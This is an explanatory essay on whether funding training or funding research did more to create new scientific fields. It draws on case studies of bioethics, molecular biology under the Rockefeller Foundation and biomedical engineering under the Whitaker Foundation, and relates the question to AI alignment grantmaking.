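# Training people or funding research: which did more to create new scientific fields, and what it means for AI alignment funders

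## What a funder of a new field can pay for

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Philanthropic foundations have funded it for about a decade, and each grant can either train a newcomer or pay for research by someone already in the field. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, does both. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its capacity-building team works to bring more talented people into work on catastrophic risks, as a team member describes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Its staff expect to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from its main partner, Good Ventures, in 2026, according to *AI safety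 is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

Other foundations made the same choice in earlier fields. The Rockefeller Foundation funded molecular biology, the Whitaker Foundation biomedical engineering, and the Hartford Foundation geriatrics. The Sloan Foundation funded cognitive science, the microbiology of buildings and, with the Russell Sage Foundation, behavioral economics. All of this was field-building, which means funding that aims to enlarge or strengthen a field, not only to obtain one result. Whether training or research did more depends partly on what happened in each case and partly on how one defines "field," "training" and "did more."

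### How to tell that a field exists

A scientific field is a lasting community of researchers with shared problems, its own jobs and training, its own journals or meetings, and funding that outlasts its first funder's support. Outsiders can look for signs of much of this, such as university posts and departments under the field's name, a journal, a regular meeting, and money from new funders. In AI safety, the wider area that includes alignment, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

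Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who compared ten academic fields that set out to develop a technology, use a similar test. They count a field as self-sustaining once it is "capable of attracting the necessary funds and expertise for future work" without relying on one small group of people or funders. Two of their three core criteria are that researchers can expect consistent funding from diverse sources and that many groups regularly apply for it. The third is a clear identity, meaning shared goals, shared basic knowledge and agreement on the main problems. Cultured meat, which scientists grow from animal cells, was not quite self-sustaining in 2010. It had a published roadmap and plenty of press coverage, but the Dutch government had recently cut the funding it had provided for years, and the field could still have faded away. By 2013 about thirty laboratories worked on it and the first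 startups had launched.

Posts matter because trained people need jobs in their field. In 1879 Wilhelm Wundt founded the world's first continuously operating psychological laboratory, in Leipzig, and the sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins later dated psychology's take-off as a discipline to that event. Mitchell Ash, in *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), doubted that their explanation applied beyond Wundt, and he traced the careers of Wundt's seventeen assistants. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four taught in foreign countries, and three obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities. The rest apparently did not go into psychology.

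New journals are easier to count. The identification of AIDS in the 1980s led to the journals *AIDS* and later *The Lancet HIV*, and nanotechnology led to *Nanotechnology* and *Nano Letters*. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) uses new journals to detect new topics. Citations can also show that a new field is forming. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) treats a new area as a merger of communities that used to be largely separate. As they merge, the works cited by the area's papers stop falling into separate clusters.

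A funder should be careful about paying directly for these signs of a new field. In astroparticle physics, which joins particle physics to astronomy and cosmology, journals, forums, coordinating bodies and funding schemes came late. *The Emergence of Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes them as stabilizing a community that had already formed around problems the older disciplines could not handle alone. Money for a journal may therefore do little if no such problem has yet drawn people together.

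### Fellowships, project grants and institutions

A fellowship gives a person money to learn or to start a research career, with no set project. A project grant pays a researcher or a team for a specific piece of research. Institution building pays for departments, centers, buildings, posts or curricula that outlast the grant.

Training people and funding research overlap a good deal. A grant to a new professor both pays for research and launches a career, and a project grant often pays the graduate students who do the work. *A Vision for the Future of Science Philanthropy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the Sloan Research Fellowships and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Investigator Program among schemes for early-career researchers, but describes their purpose as giving those researchers the means to push their fields forward. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement,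 a foundation, runs meetings called Scialogs, where small groups of early-career scientists propose speculative projects on the spot. The foundation and its partners then fund some of the projects, so each meeting combines a conference, recruitment and a round of project grants. Some donors set up their own institutes instead of making grants, as the Simons Foundation did with the Flatiron Institute for computational science.

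Spending on research and training overlaps, which makes the accounts hard to interpret. Suppose a foundation gives a laboratory $1 million and the laboratory spends $400,000 of it on doctoral students. One historian will record the whole grant as research, and another will record 40 percent of it as training. They will disagree about the foundation's strategy even though they agree on the facts.

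### What "did more" can mean

"Did more" can mean "had a larger effect per dollar." A grant's effect is the difference between the state of a field some years later (the number of working researchers, for example) and the state it would have reached without the grant. Dividing that difference by the grant's cost gives the effect per dollar. A funder with one more grant to make wants to know the effect of the next dollar, which may differ a lot from the average over all the dollars already spent.

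Saying that research did more may instead mean that it had an effect nothing else could have had. Snodin and Kinniment identify quantum computing as the only one of their ten fields in which a theoretical result dramatically changed how important people thought the technology was. That result, Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, showed that a quantum computer could break widely used codes, and within two years US agencies were calling for proposals. Stipends for students would not have changed people's minds in this way, although a stipend might well have supported Shor.

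Some claims are only about whether training or research funding came first. Training programs need teachers, so some research may have to come before any training. A funder can use this order to decide what to fund at the start, but it doesn't show which has the larger effect per dollar ten years later.

All three senses depend on Y₀, what would have happened without the funding. Y₁ can be counted, but nobody can observe Y₀. Another funder might have stepped in, or the same people might have entered the field unpaid. *Building the field of AI safety* counts a few dozen people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI and much of it to recruiting and training. That may be right, but the division rests on judgment, because nobody can observe how much the field would have grown if public interest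 had risen and nobody had run a training program.

Studying only fields that succeeded also biases the comparison. Suppose funders relied on fellowships in forty young fields and on project grants in ten, and eight of the forty and five of the ten survived. A historian who studies only the thirteen survivors finds that most relied on fellowships and concludes that fellowships work better, even though the survival rate was 20 percent with fellowships and 50 percent with project grants.

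Snodin and Kinniment recorded whether each field had "risk tolerant" funding, meaning more than about $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from sources that accept a fair chance of failure. All eight of their self-sustaining fields had it beforehand, but the two fields that never became self-sustaining had also had it for a decade or more, so its presence did not distinguish the two groups.

### Muehlhauser's case studies

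When Coefficient Giving's AI program was young, Luke Muehlhauser looked for historical lessons for it in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He covered eight cases: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He chose them mostly for their resemblance to research on risks from advanced AI, as the foundation saw that field in mid-2016, and for the availability of helpful sources. Choosing by available sources probably favors successes, since historians write more about fields that grew. He studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warns that his impressions of the other cases are even more likely to be mistaken.

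His main finding is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. For an academic field, they include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centers and requests for proposals. He also found that fields differed widely in who paid, how actively the funders steered, and how much of the growth came from outside events.

Bioethics shows both findings. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation and others paid to start the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published what became the leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which within three years had 20 full-time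 scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early hires wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the standard text. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent of schools did.

Muehlhauser puts the cost at $10 million to $20 million through the 1970s. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without the early funders, though he says this is hard to know. Robert Baker's history of American medical ethics, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives a reason for doubt. Europe had the same disruptive technologies, but its medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier. If Baker is right, the American foundations were paying people to fill a gap left by the American Medical Association, and the same money would have bought much less in the Netherlands.

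Law and economics, the part of the conservative legal movement that succeeded earliest, comes closer to a test of training. Henry Manne, a legal scholar and fundraiser, ran economics seminars for law professors and federal judges, and a fellowship program that put economics students through law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 obtained academic positions. The Olin Foundation, which had learned of the subject from Manne, then paid for programs and centers at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. Placing half the fellows in academic jobs is a good result, but the subject was unusually easy to enter because a newly trained scholar could do important work at once, which is not true of every young field. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than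 a dollar tomorrow.

This evidence doesn't show which types of funding work best. Where funders paid for nearly everything on the list, often at the same center, nobody can separate the effect of the fellowships from the effect of the research. Muehlhauser mostly reports spending by field, not by type of funding, and he has no pair of similar fields in which one received money only for training and the other only for research.

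### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of his cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very slowly, though philanthropists kept them going for decades. Cryonics is the low-temperature preservation of people whom current medicine can't save, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies such as Alcor had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's 1980s proposal for tiny machines that would build almost any physically possible structure by bonding atoms with great precision. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is ordinary chemistry and materials science.

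Muehlhauser noticed the same pattern in both fields. Advocates wrote for a broad public before they had done much technical work, and they won a lot of media attention. They also spoke dismissively of the neighboring sciences, cryobiology and chemistry, where they might have found recruits and research money. Established scientists resented the attention, which some wrongly believed had brought in a lot of money, and they worked to keep the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists publicly called cryonicists frauds, changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

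Scientists may instead have stayed away because the two ideas were not feasible, or not yet feasible. Muehlhauser concedes that this might account for everything. Snodin and Kinniment's comparison does not settle the question. The two fields in it that failed to become self-sustaining were atomically precise manufacturing, a later name for Drexler's program, and an anti-aging research program. Both faced resistance from mainstream scientists and lacked early prototypes, while all eight successful fields had prototypes and no such resistance in the year they became self-sustaining. But an infeasible idea would also lack prototypes. Snodin also suspects that he and Kinniment came across these two fields because they moved in futurist circles, where very ambitious ideas that annoy mainstream scientists are common.

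Publicity can also help before the science exists. *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020), a study by the advocacy charity Animal Ethics, traces animal welfare science back to Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines*, a popular exposé of factory farming from 1964. Public concern, especially in Britain, led to government funding and to laws on how farmers must keep animals. The funding and laws created work for scientists who had previously shown little interest. Harrison's readers wanted something that governments could pay existing scientists to study, and it is hard to see an equivalent for cryonics.

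### Comparisons across fields

Animal Ethics drew on published histories and interviews with scholars to compare animal welfare science, conservation biology and cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds under natural conditions. The first two, which are the stronger fields, had outside money and demand, while cognitive ethology had little of either. Its founder, Donald Griffin, avoided moral questions so as not to make the field more controversial, and animal organizations did not fund it because they saw no practical use in it. It remains small, with no society or specialized journal, though its ideas have spread into other disciplines. Animal Ethics acknowledges that Griffin's caution may have been a result of the weak support rather than its cause.

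Snodin and Kinniment took a more quantitative approach. For each of their ten fields, they recorded which of 29 conditions held each year, such as a working prototype, a high-profile paper or a network of researchers in regular contact. Fields that met fewer than about 13 conditions were unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, and fields that met more than 20 were fairly likely to. The eight fields that succeeded took a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining after the first deliberate work, with a range of 5 to 63. Snodin and Kinniment take the pattern as a mild argument against looking for one decisive intervention. Snodin points out a weakness in the method, which is that the same person judged both the conditions and the year of success, usually after 10 to 20 hours of reading. The method also can't isolate the effect of training, because it counts researchers as available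 whenever a neighboring field contains suitable people, whether or not anyone paid to train them.

Their short histories do suggest how research can draw people into a field. Ned Seeman worked on DNA nanotechnology for about twenty years, largely alone, until the results in the early 2000s were good enough that many new groups joined. In genetic circuits, by contrast, US government money first brought interested scientists together, and two influential papers followed.

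Animal Ethics suggests that outsiders first pay for researchers, small projects and small meetings, and add modest training programs later. Conferences, societies, journals and training programs all mattered in at least some of its cases, but they may be unfeasible at the start, when too few scientists care about the subject to attend, submit papers or teach. In AI safety, by contrast, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that, because the field was so small, the funder first paid mainly for early-stage research centers and for talent pipelines, the courses, fellowships and first jobs that bring people into a field. AI safety could draw on the many students and professors in computer science departments, whereas few veterinary scientists in the 1960s took any interest in animal welfare.

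## Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

Molecular biology explains living things by the structure and behavior of their molecules, especially DNA and proteins. It took shape between the 1930s and the 1950s, when researchers used the instruments of physics and chemistry to study old questions about heredity and the cell. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of that work. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, credits the Foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting" the field, though some historians think this is far too much credit. The officer who ran the program published accounts of how much went to training and how much to research, so the case is useful for comparing the two.

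### Laboratories and fellowships in the 1920s

Until 1928 three boards gave Rockefeller money to the natural sciences. The General Education Board worked only in the United States, and the Rockefeller Foundation concentrated on medicine and public health. The International Education Board, started in 1923 under Wickliffe Rose, could spend anywhere. By 1932 the three had appropriated about $43.8 million for the natural sciences, according to a review by Warren Weaver, the officer in charge from 1932 to 1959, in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958). The physical sciences received nearly four times as much as biology. Nearly 40 percent of the money was broad aid, often for buildings or endowment. Some single items were large, such as $6 million for the 200-inch telescope on Mount Palomar.

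Hardly any of this money went to specific research projects. The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), puts the share at 1.6 percent for the International Education Board and 1.1 percent for the General Education Board. He attributes this to the trustees' fear that a rich private body would be accused of dictating to scientists. Gifts of buildings and endowments left universities to decide what their scientists did. As early as 1916, according to Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978), the Foundation had turned down a request for a modest $50,000 for individual research grants.

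Fellowships avoided the same accusation. The Foundation gave the money to the American National Research Council, whose committees chose the fellows for their achievements or promise. This arrangement dates from 1919, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and along with laboratory grants it helped build up American physics and chemistry. Of the $15.6 million that the Foundation itself gave to the natural sciences up to 1932, 23 percent went to fellowships and travel grants. From 1929 to 1932 it spent $1.86 million on the Council's fellowships and $1.63 million on research, most of which universities could spend as they liked.

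Meanwhile, American universities were growing. They awarded 615 doctorates in 1920 and 3,290 in 1940, and by the mid-1920s eight private universities had endowments of $20 million or more. Kohler quotes Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and the Rockefeller family's lawyer, who wrote in 1927 that the Foundation's sums were now "relatively insignificant" beside what the country spent on higher education. Fosdick merged the boards in 1928 and made the advancement of knowledge, meaning mostly university research, the new Foundation's main aim. The Foundation therefore turned to research when others were already paying to train growing numbers of scientists.

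### Weaver chooses biology

Weaver was a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin. He had written a textbook on electromagnetism with Max Mason, who became the Foundation's president in 1930 and brought him to New York. According to *Warren Weaver* (1987), a memoir by the mathematician Mina Rees, Weaver considered himself a good teacher and organizer but thought he lacked the creative spark of a researcher. He also protested that he had no training in biology.

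Another officer might well have funded other fields. Mason's previous choice, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had proposed research underlying agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in August 1931. Kohler considers the choice of fields historically contingent and largely dependent on Weaver's preferences.

Weaver, who had roughly $2 million a year to spend, argued to the trustees that biologists could now study living things with the tools of the physical sciences. In his view, physicists could already handle problems with two or three variables, such as the path of a billiard ball, and problems with billions of variables, such as the motion of gas molecules, which they handled by taking averages. Living things fell between the two, with dozens of factors that all affect one another. Weaver later called these problems of "organized complexity."

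In 1933 the trustees agreed to concentrate on chosen fields, and the officers began looking for the best people within them. Earlier officers had mostly looked for eminent scientists and strong universities in any science. The program was called "vital processes" and "experimental biology" before the Foundation's 1938 annual report introduced "molecular biology," probably the first use of the term.

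The Depression narrowed the program further. The yield on the Foundation's securities fell from 6.59 percent of book value in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933, and one trustee wanted to move a large part of the money into the study of crime. After a review in 1934, the Foundation trimmed the National Research Council fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine, and abolished its unrestricted research grants to universities. Weaver kept his biology program and added fellowships tied to it, so the Foundation was cutting general scientific training just as it began to support molecular biology.

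Some of the experts the trustees consulted that year objected to the idea of planning research. Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, feared that scientists would take up subjects just to get the Foundation's grants. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to direct research in biology. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school and a trustee, was friendlier, but he expected knowledge to accumulate slowly and thought it might prove profoundly important after a few decades; James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA 19 years later.

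### How the grants worked

Weaver's officers traveled constantly and kept diaries of whom they met. In 1936 one of them, Frank Blair Hanson, noted that the geneticist George Beadle was a "man to watch" and wrote down what graduate students were paid, according to DNA from the Beginning's *One gene makes one protein*. Another, Gerard Pomerat, visited the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge on April 1, 1953, and recorded the excitement over Watson and Crick's work, according to a caption in the DNA Learning Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation funded Beadle's experiments*. At first Weaver relied on the National Research Council's committees to judge people. As he learned whose opinions to trust, he began to choose projects and seek out applicants himself.

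Weaver mainly gave project grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. A typical grant paid for a physical technique that a group from several disciplines would apply to a biological problem. Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University received one to use heavy water in biological research. Niels Bohr, George de Hevesy and August Krogh received another to use radioactive isotopes in physiology, which let them trace where a substance goes in the body. The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg received money to develop the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules separate by weight. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 such projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

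Kohler shows that the project grant suited everyone at the foundation in New York. It was large enough that the trustees did not complain about spreading money too thinly and small enough not to look extravagant, and the universities paid for buildings and upkeep. Weaver could choose projects that fit his plan, and he often discreetly influenced their content. He had wanted to combine several kinds of aid, including larger grants to institutions and grants of $100 to $1,000 for former fellows in their first jobs. The financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced him to suspend both, and the project grant became the main form of aid partly by default.

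Grants usually lasted three years, but the Foundation supported many recipients for much longer. It funded one biochemist for nearly all of the twenty-two years before he won a Nobel Prize. A joint group of physicists and microbiologists at Utrecht and Delft, in the Netherlands, began work with Foundation money in the mid-1930s and was still receiving it in 1957.

After the Second World War the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and other agencies began to pay for American biology on a much larger scale. From about 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation reduced its project support in the United States and gave a few outstanding leaders flexible grants for five or seven years. A recipient could spend the money on anything in his research program. In any one year he could draw up to about 50 percent more than the annual average, and he kept whatever he did not spend. This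 research funding also kept young scientists in the field. In an example from a 1953 internal memorandum, which Weaver quotes in his review for the Foundation, a laboratory head could promise next year's stipend to a young man with a competing job offer, months before a short-term grant would have come through to cover it.

### What the accounts show

Weaver's program appropriated $88.3 million between January 1932 and January 1959. His review divides the total by type of spending. The last column below leaves out field operations, the agricultural and virus research done by the Foundation's own staff.

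| Type of spending | Share of total | Amount | Share without field operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 62.5% | $55.2 million | 74.8% |
| Fellowships | 13.5% | $11.9 million | 16.1% |
| Field operations | 16.4% | $14.5 million | – |
| Endowment | 4.0% | $3.5 million | 4.8% |
| Buildings | 3.6% | $3.2 million | 4.3% |

By these figures, Weaver spent more than four dollars on research for every dollar on fellowships. But the table covers much more than molecular biology. Agriculture took 32.4 percent of the total and virus research 5.5 percent, and both included ordinary grants and fellowships as well as field operations. Only $48.9 million went to experimental biology, and almost half of that was basic support, which the accounts do not assign to any one discipline.

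Fellowships made up at most about 22 percent of the money for biology. That would be their share if none had gone to agriculture or virus research, because the whole 13.5 points would then fall within the remaining 62.1 percent of the money. The true share must be lower, since the Foundation did train agricultural scientists. Weaver warns that another accountant would have classified many items differently, but reclassifying a few of them would not bring the fellowship share close to that of research.

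Even so, the accounts probably understate spending on training, because research grants to university laboratories often support graduate students too. The program's total also leaves out more than $134 million that the Foundation appropriated over the same years for medical research, medical education and public health. Weaver says this spending supplied some of the knowledge, facilities and personnel on which the advances in biology depended.

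Weaver wrote that money for a well-run fellowship program is probably "the safest and best money a foundation can spend," provided that fellows are selected with great care and then given freedom to develop. From 1932 to 1958, about 1,400 people held Rockefeller fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture, mostly to study abroad.

Weaver's praise for fellowships is compatible with spending four times as much on research. The $11.9 million for 1,400 fellows comes to about $8,500 each, while a typical project grant in the 1930s, when a dollar bought more, was about $20,000. A foundation can give fellowships to every excellent candidate it finds and still have most of its money left. Weaver also meant that the two kinds of aid should follow each other. His rule was to find able, well-trained people and support them, and he thought that anyone giving lasting support to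 an area must also help recruit and train its next generation.

His high opinion of fellowships came from long experience, but he had no comparison to support it. In the same review he calls each research grant "an experiment without a control," since nobody can know what would have happened without it. The same is true of each fellowship. He also considered any attempt to measure the program's results foolish.

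### Fifteen of eighteen Nobel laureates

The most common evidence for the program's success is a count of Nobel Prizes, which Weaver's present-day admirers often repeat. In Rees's version, Beadle identified eighteen laureates from 1954 to 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology, and the Rockefeller Foundation had helped fifteen of them. Weaver thought it more important that the help had come, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize.

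Retellings have altered Beadle's figures. Some describe eighteen prizes, but Beadle was counting laureates, three of whom (Beadle himself, Edward Tatum and Joshua Lederberg) shared the 1958 prize in physiology or medicine. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, says that the Foundation had supported all but one of the eighteen. Beadle was not neutral either, since the Foundation had paid for his own experiments.

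Even the correct count is weaker evidence of the grants' effect than it seems. The nineteen-year gap does show that the officers were not simply giving money to famous people, since it places the first support, on average, between the mid-1930s and the mid-1940s, when most of the later laureates were still early in their careers. But the count has no comparison group. If the Foundation supported about 80 percent of able researchers in the area, then about 80 percent of the laureates would have had its help even if the grants made no difference. The actual share was fifteen out of eighteen, or 83 percent. To learn anything about the effect of the money, one would need to know how many equally promising scientists went without it and what became of them.

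Beadle's count also combines fellowships and research grants as "assistance," so it cannot help a funder choose between them. Individual cases are a little more informative. Max Delbrück, who won his Nobel Prize in 1969, too late for Beadle's list, was already a trained physicist when a Rockefeller fellowship took him from Berlin to the California Institute of Technology in 1937. The Foundation continued to support him into the mid-1940s. He told Weaver in 1967 that without this help he would hardly have been able to make his contributions to biology. This is strong testimony, though it comes from a grantee, and it does not separate the effect of the fellowship from that of the later support.

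### Historians on Weaver's influence

Weaver judged his own influence differently at different times. In 1936 he told the trustees that much of the support so far had increased the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature or quality. He thought the real success was a few changes of direction that would not otherwise have happened, and he listed the scientists involved, among them Linus Pauling, William Astbury and Bohr's group. By 1970, when he wrote his autobiography, he believed that the money had been vital in accelerating molecular biology and "even in initiating" it. The discoveries of the 1950s and the way he remembered the earlier years may have raised his estimate.

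Some of the program's choices look poor in retrospect. Weaver's 1936 list included the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, whose theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong. The program also paid for work on radiation that dividing cells supposedly gave off, which most scientists had stopped believing in by the end of the 1930s.

Kohler presents Weaver as a new type of patron, a "manager of science" who set priorities for a large area and found people to carry them out, but did not supervise their work. His article is mainly about how this role arose, but he also describes an effect on biochemistry. Most of the program's grants in that area went to people outside the discipline, including chemists, physicists and mathematicians. He writes that by the late 1930s there was a new generation of biochemists who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and that many of them came from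 the Rockefeller program. Some of the research grants therefore also served as training.

Lily Kay goes further in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), her history of molecular biology at the California Institute of Technology. She argues that the field grew through systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors to steer biology toward a shared vision of science and society. In her account, the Foundation had a large influence, which it exercised through an alliance with scientists who already shared most of its goals.

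Pnina Abir-Am had taken nearly the opposite view in 1982, arguing that historians overstated the Foundation's part in the rise of molecular biology. In her account, Weaver's policy mainly transferred techniques from physics and chemistry to biology, and the biologists were subordinate to the physical scientists in the joint projects. If so, the program funded better measurements for existing lines of work, and the new ideas came from elsewhere.

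Four historians replied in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984, and she answered them in the same issue. John Fuerst argued that a verdict on the policy depends on how one defines molecular biology. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was as central to the program as she supposed. Robert Olby brought up Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, who both studied the structure of large biological molecules. Ditta Bartels discussed whether the policy had succeeded or failed.

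Fuerst's point about definitions matters a good deal. If molecular biology means using physical methods to study the large molecules of life, the Foundation was funding much of it in the 1930s and even named it. If it means studying how genes store and copy information, fewer of the early grants count, because many went to work on hormones, vitamins and respiration. The definition also affects Beadle's list of laureates, who only had to have worked on "one or another aspect" of the field.

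Abir-Am's claim that biologists were subordinate does not fit the spectroscopy projects at Chicago and Utrecht, which studied living matter by the light it absorbs or gives off. At Utrecht the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Jan Kluyver directed the work together. At Chicago progress suffered whenever no biologist was available, and a similar project at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran into trouble for the same reason. These projects suggest that instruments alone achieved little, though they are too few to settle how the whole program worked.

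### Did the grants need people who were already trained?

Weaver's project grants may have worked because physics and chemistry had already produced plenty of trained people for him to recruit. The order of events fits this explanation. Rockefeller money paid for laboratories and fellowships in the physical sciences through the 1920s, and the biology program began in 1932 and 1933. Delbrück earned his doctorate in physics at Göttingen in 1930. A Rockefeller fellowship in 1931 and 1932 paid for him to work with Bohr in Copenhagen and the physicist Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich, years before the fellowship that took him to California. When Beadle needed a biochemist for his new Stanford laboratory in 1937, he could hire Tatum, and the Foundation then paid for their experiments. Tatum was 28 and already had a doctorate from Wisconsin and a year at Utrecht, as Luna relates in *Twenty-four visits to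 Stockholm*, a history of Nobel laureates connected with Rockefeller University.

Weaver preferred biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which had good laboratories and a supply of recruits. He gave much less to biophysics, which he called an "orphan subject" in 1938. He wrote that able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession that offered so little chance of a permanent job. Building up biophysics would have required professorships, laboratories, and systematic recruitment and training, which the Foundation was not willing to take on. Biophysics lacked absorptive capacity, meaning that it could not supervise, employ and pay many newly trained people. More fellowships would not have solved that problem without jobs to follow them.

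A shortage of specialists could also limit what research money achieved. Weaver complained that American organic chemistry, especially the study of natural substances, was so weak that it critically limited his program in the United States. He counted fewer than five leaders in the subject there. Europe had more, so he backed chemists such as Robert Robinson at Oxford. This suggests that grants could not quickly create expertise.

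Although trained people were already available, the grants probably led physicists and chemists to move into biology sooner, even if many of them would have done so eventually. Chemists had been promoting biology as a field full of opportunities since the 1920s, and Kohler notes that some physical scientists turned to it in the Depression to restore their declining prestige. But moving between disciplines took money, and the Foundation had few rivals. According to Rees, its $2 million a year for the natural sciences was a large percentage of all the funds available for research in the United States in 1932. Abir-Am herself, in the title of a later article, *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (2010), contrasts the Foundation's "solitary splendor" between the wars with its "me too" agenda in the 1950s.

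In 1984 the Foundation began a program on the molecular biology of rice, a crop for which scientists had no DNA map. It gave research grants to well-qualified laboratories at universities such as Cornell and Stanford, and had to persuade some scientists to take up the subject. Many of the countries that depended on rice had few laboratories or specialists, so in those countries the Foundation paid for graduate, dissertation and postdoctoral fellowships and placed its own staff. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that researchers had a DNA map by 1988 and the first genetic transformation of rice by 1990. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part by the time the program ended in 2000.

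## Biomedical engineering and the Whitaker Foundation

Biomedical engineering applies engineering methods to medicine and biology, for example in artificial joints, medical imaging and lab-grown tissue. Warren Weaver had largely avoided biophysics because it lacked permanent jobs, but the Whitaker Foundation paid universities to create such jobs in biomedical engineering. Between 1976 and 2006 it awarded $805 million, more than $710 million of it in this field, and then closed as planned.

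### The field in 1976

Uncas Whitaker was an engineer and lawyer who built AMP, a maker of electrical connectors, into a company with 45,000 employees. He gave money to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so that Harvard medical students could also earn an engineering degree. The Whitaker Foundation began with his bequest after he died in 1975. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, the foundation made its first research grant in 1976, to a physician who had invented a device for weaning patients off heart-lung machines.

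The Roundtable credits the foundation with "essentially" inventing the discipline. By its account, researchers in the field had nowhere to apply for funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, regularly rejected proposals with a lot of engineering in them and considered them the responsibility of the National Science Foundation, which thought that engineering proposals with a lot of medicine in them belonged at the NIH.

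The gap was real, but the field already existed, and the federal government had paid for training in it before the Whitaker Foundation funded anything. Peter Katona, an engineer who joined the foundation in 1991 and later became its president, writes in the Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering* that in the 1960s and early 1970s the NIH gave training grants and the National Science Foundation gave individual research grants. Boston University started its department in 1966, the society was founded in 1968, and by 1975 about 40 American programs granted degrees.

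The field then stalled. Katona recalls that in the late 1970s and 1980s its promises proved too bold. Mathematical models of the body rarely revealed how it worked, hospitals struggled to introduce computer-based records, and medical companies were not yet looking for biomedical engineers. Many of the programs were loose groups of professors from other departments. By 1990, after fourteen years of grants from the foundation, the number of degree-granting programs had risen only to about 50.

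### The decision to spend everything

*A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) reports that Whitaker provided for his foundation to close so that it would not outlive its purpose and become a bureaucracy. The foundation's governing committee chose biomedical engineering because it thought that a lot of money over a short time could make a large difference there. In 1991 the committee set the closing date at 2006.

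The Whitaker Foundation's annual spending rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, according to Wilson in *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. When Wilson wrote, a few years before the foundation closed, it had spent $575 million since 1992. The foundation therefore awarded more than 70 percent of its money in the second half of its life.

Spending the principal explains some of this increase. A foundation with $100 million that earns 5 percent a year can spend $5 million a year forever. If it instead aims to reach zero after 15 years, it can spend a constant amount S each year, where

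S = 100 × 0.05 / (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ≈ $9.6 million.

The annual budget almost doubles. Whitaker's more than quadrupled, so at that rate of return its endowment must also have grown, or it had previously spent much less than it earned.

The closing date also affected the universities that applied. They knew the foundation could not renew grants after 2006, so any university that used a grant to hire a professor had to work out who would pay the salary afterward.

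### From research grants to departments

The foundation at first spent most of its money on research, and it came to focus its research grants on young faculty members who had not yet won a federal grant. By the end it had made close to 1,500 of these grants, which funded projects and also launched careers.

The foundation then began offering graduate fellowships. In the first competition, 122 students applied for up to 30 fellowships (Veggeberg, *Bioengineering Grad Students To Begin Receiving Whitaker Foundation Support*). Each offered $27,000 in stipends plus education and travel expenses. The foundation expected to support up to 150 students at a time once the program reached full size. The program supported just over 400 fellows in all.

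The largest change was in institution building. The foundation hired Katona in 1991 to design grants that would improve university programs or start new ones, according to UNC Charlotte's *Board of Advisors*. Katona had chaired the biomedical engineering department at Case Western Reserve University and had just spent two years running the National Science Foundation's program in the subject, so he knew what departments lacked. But when he later judged what had worked, he was partly judging his own programs.

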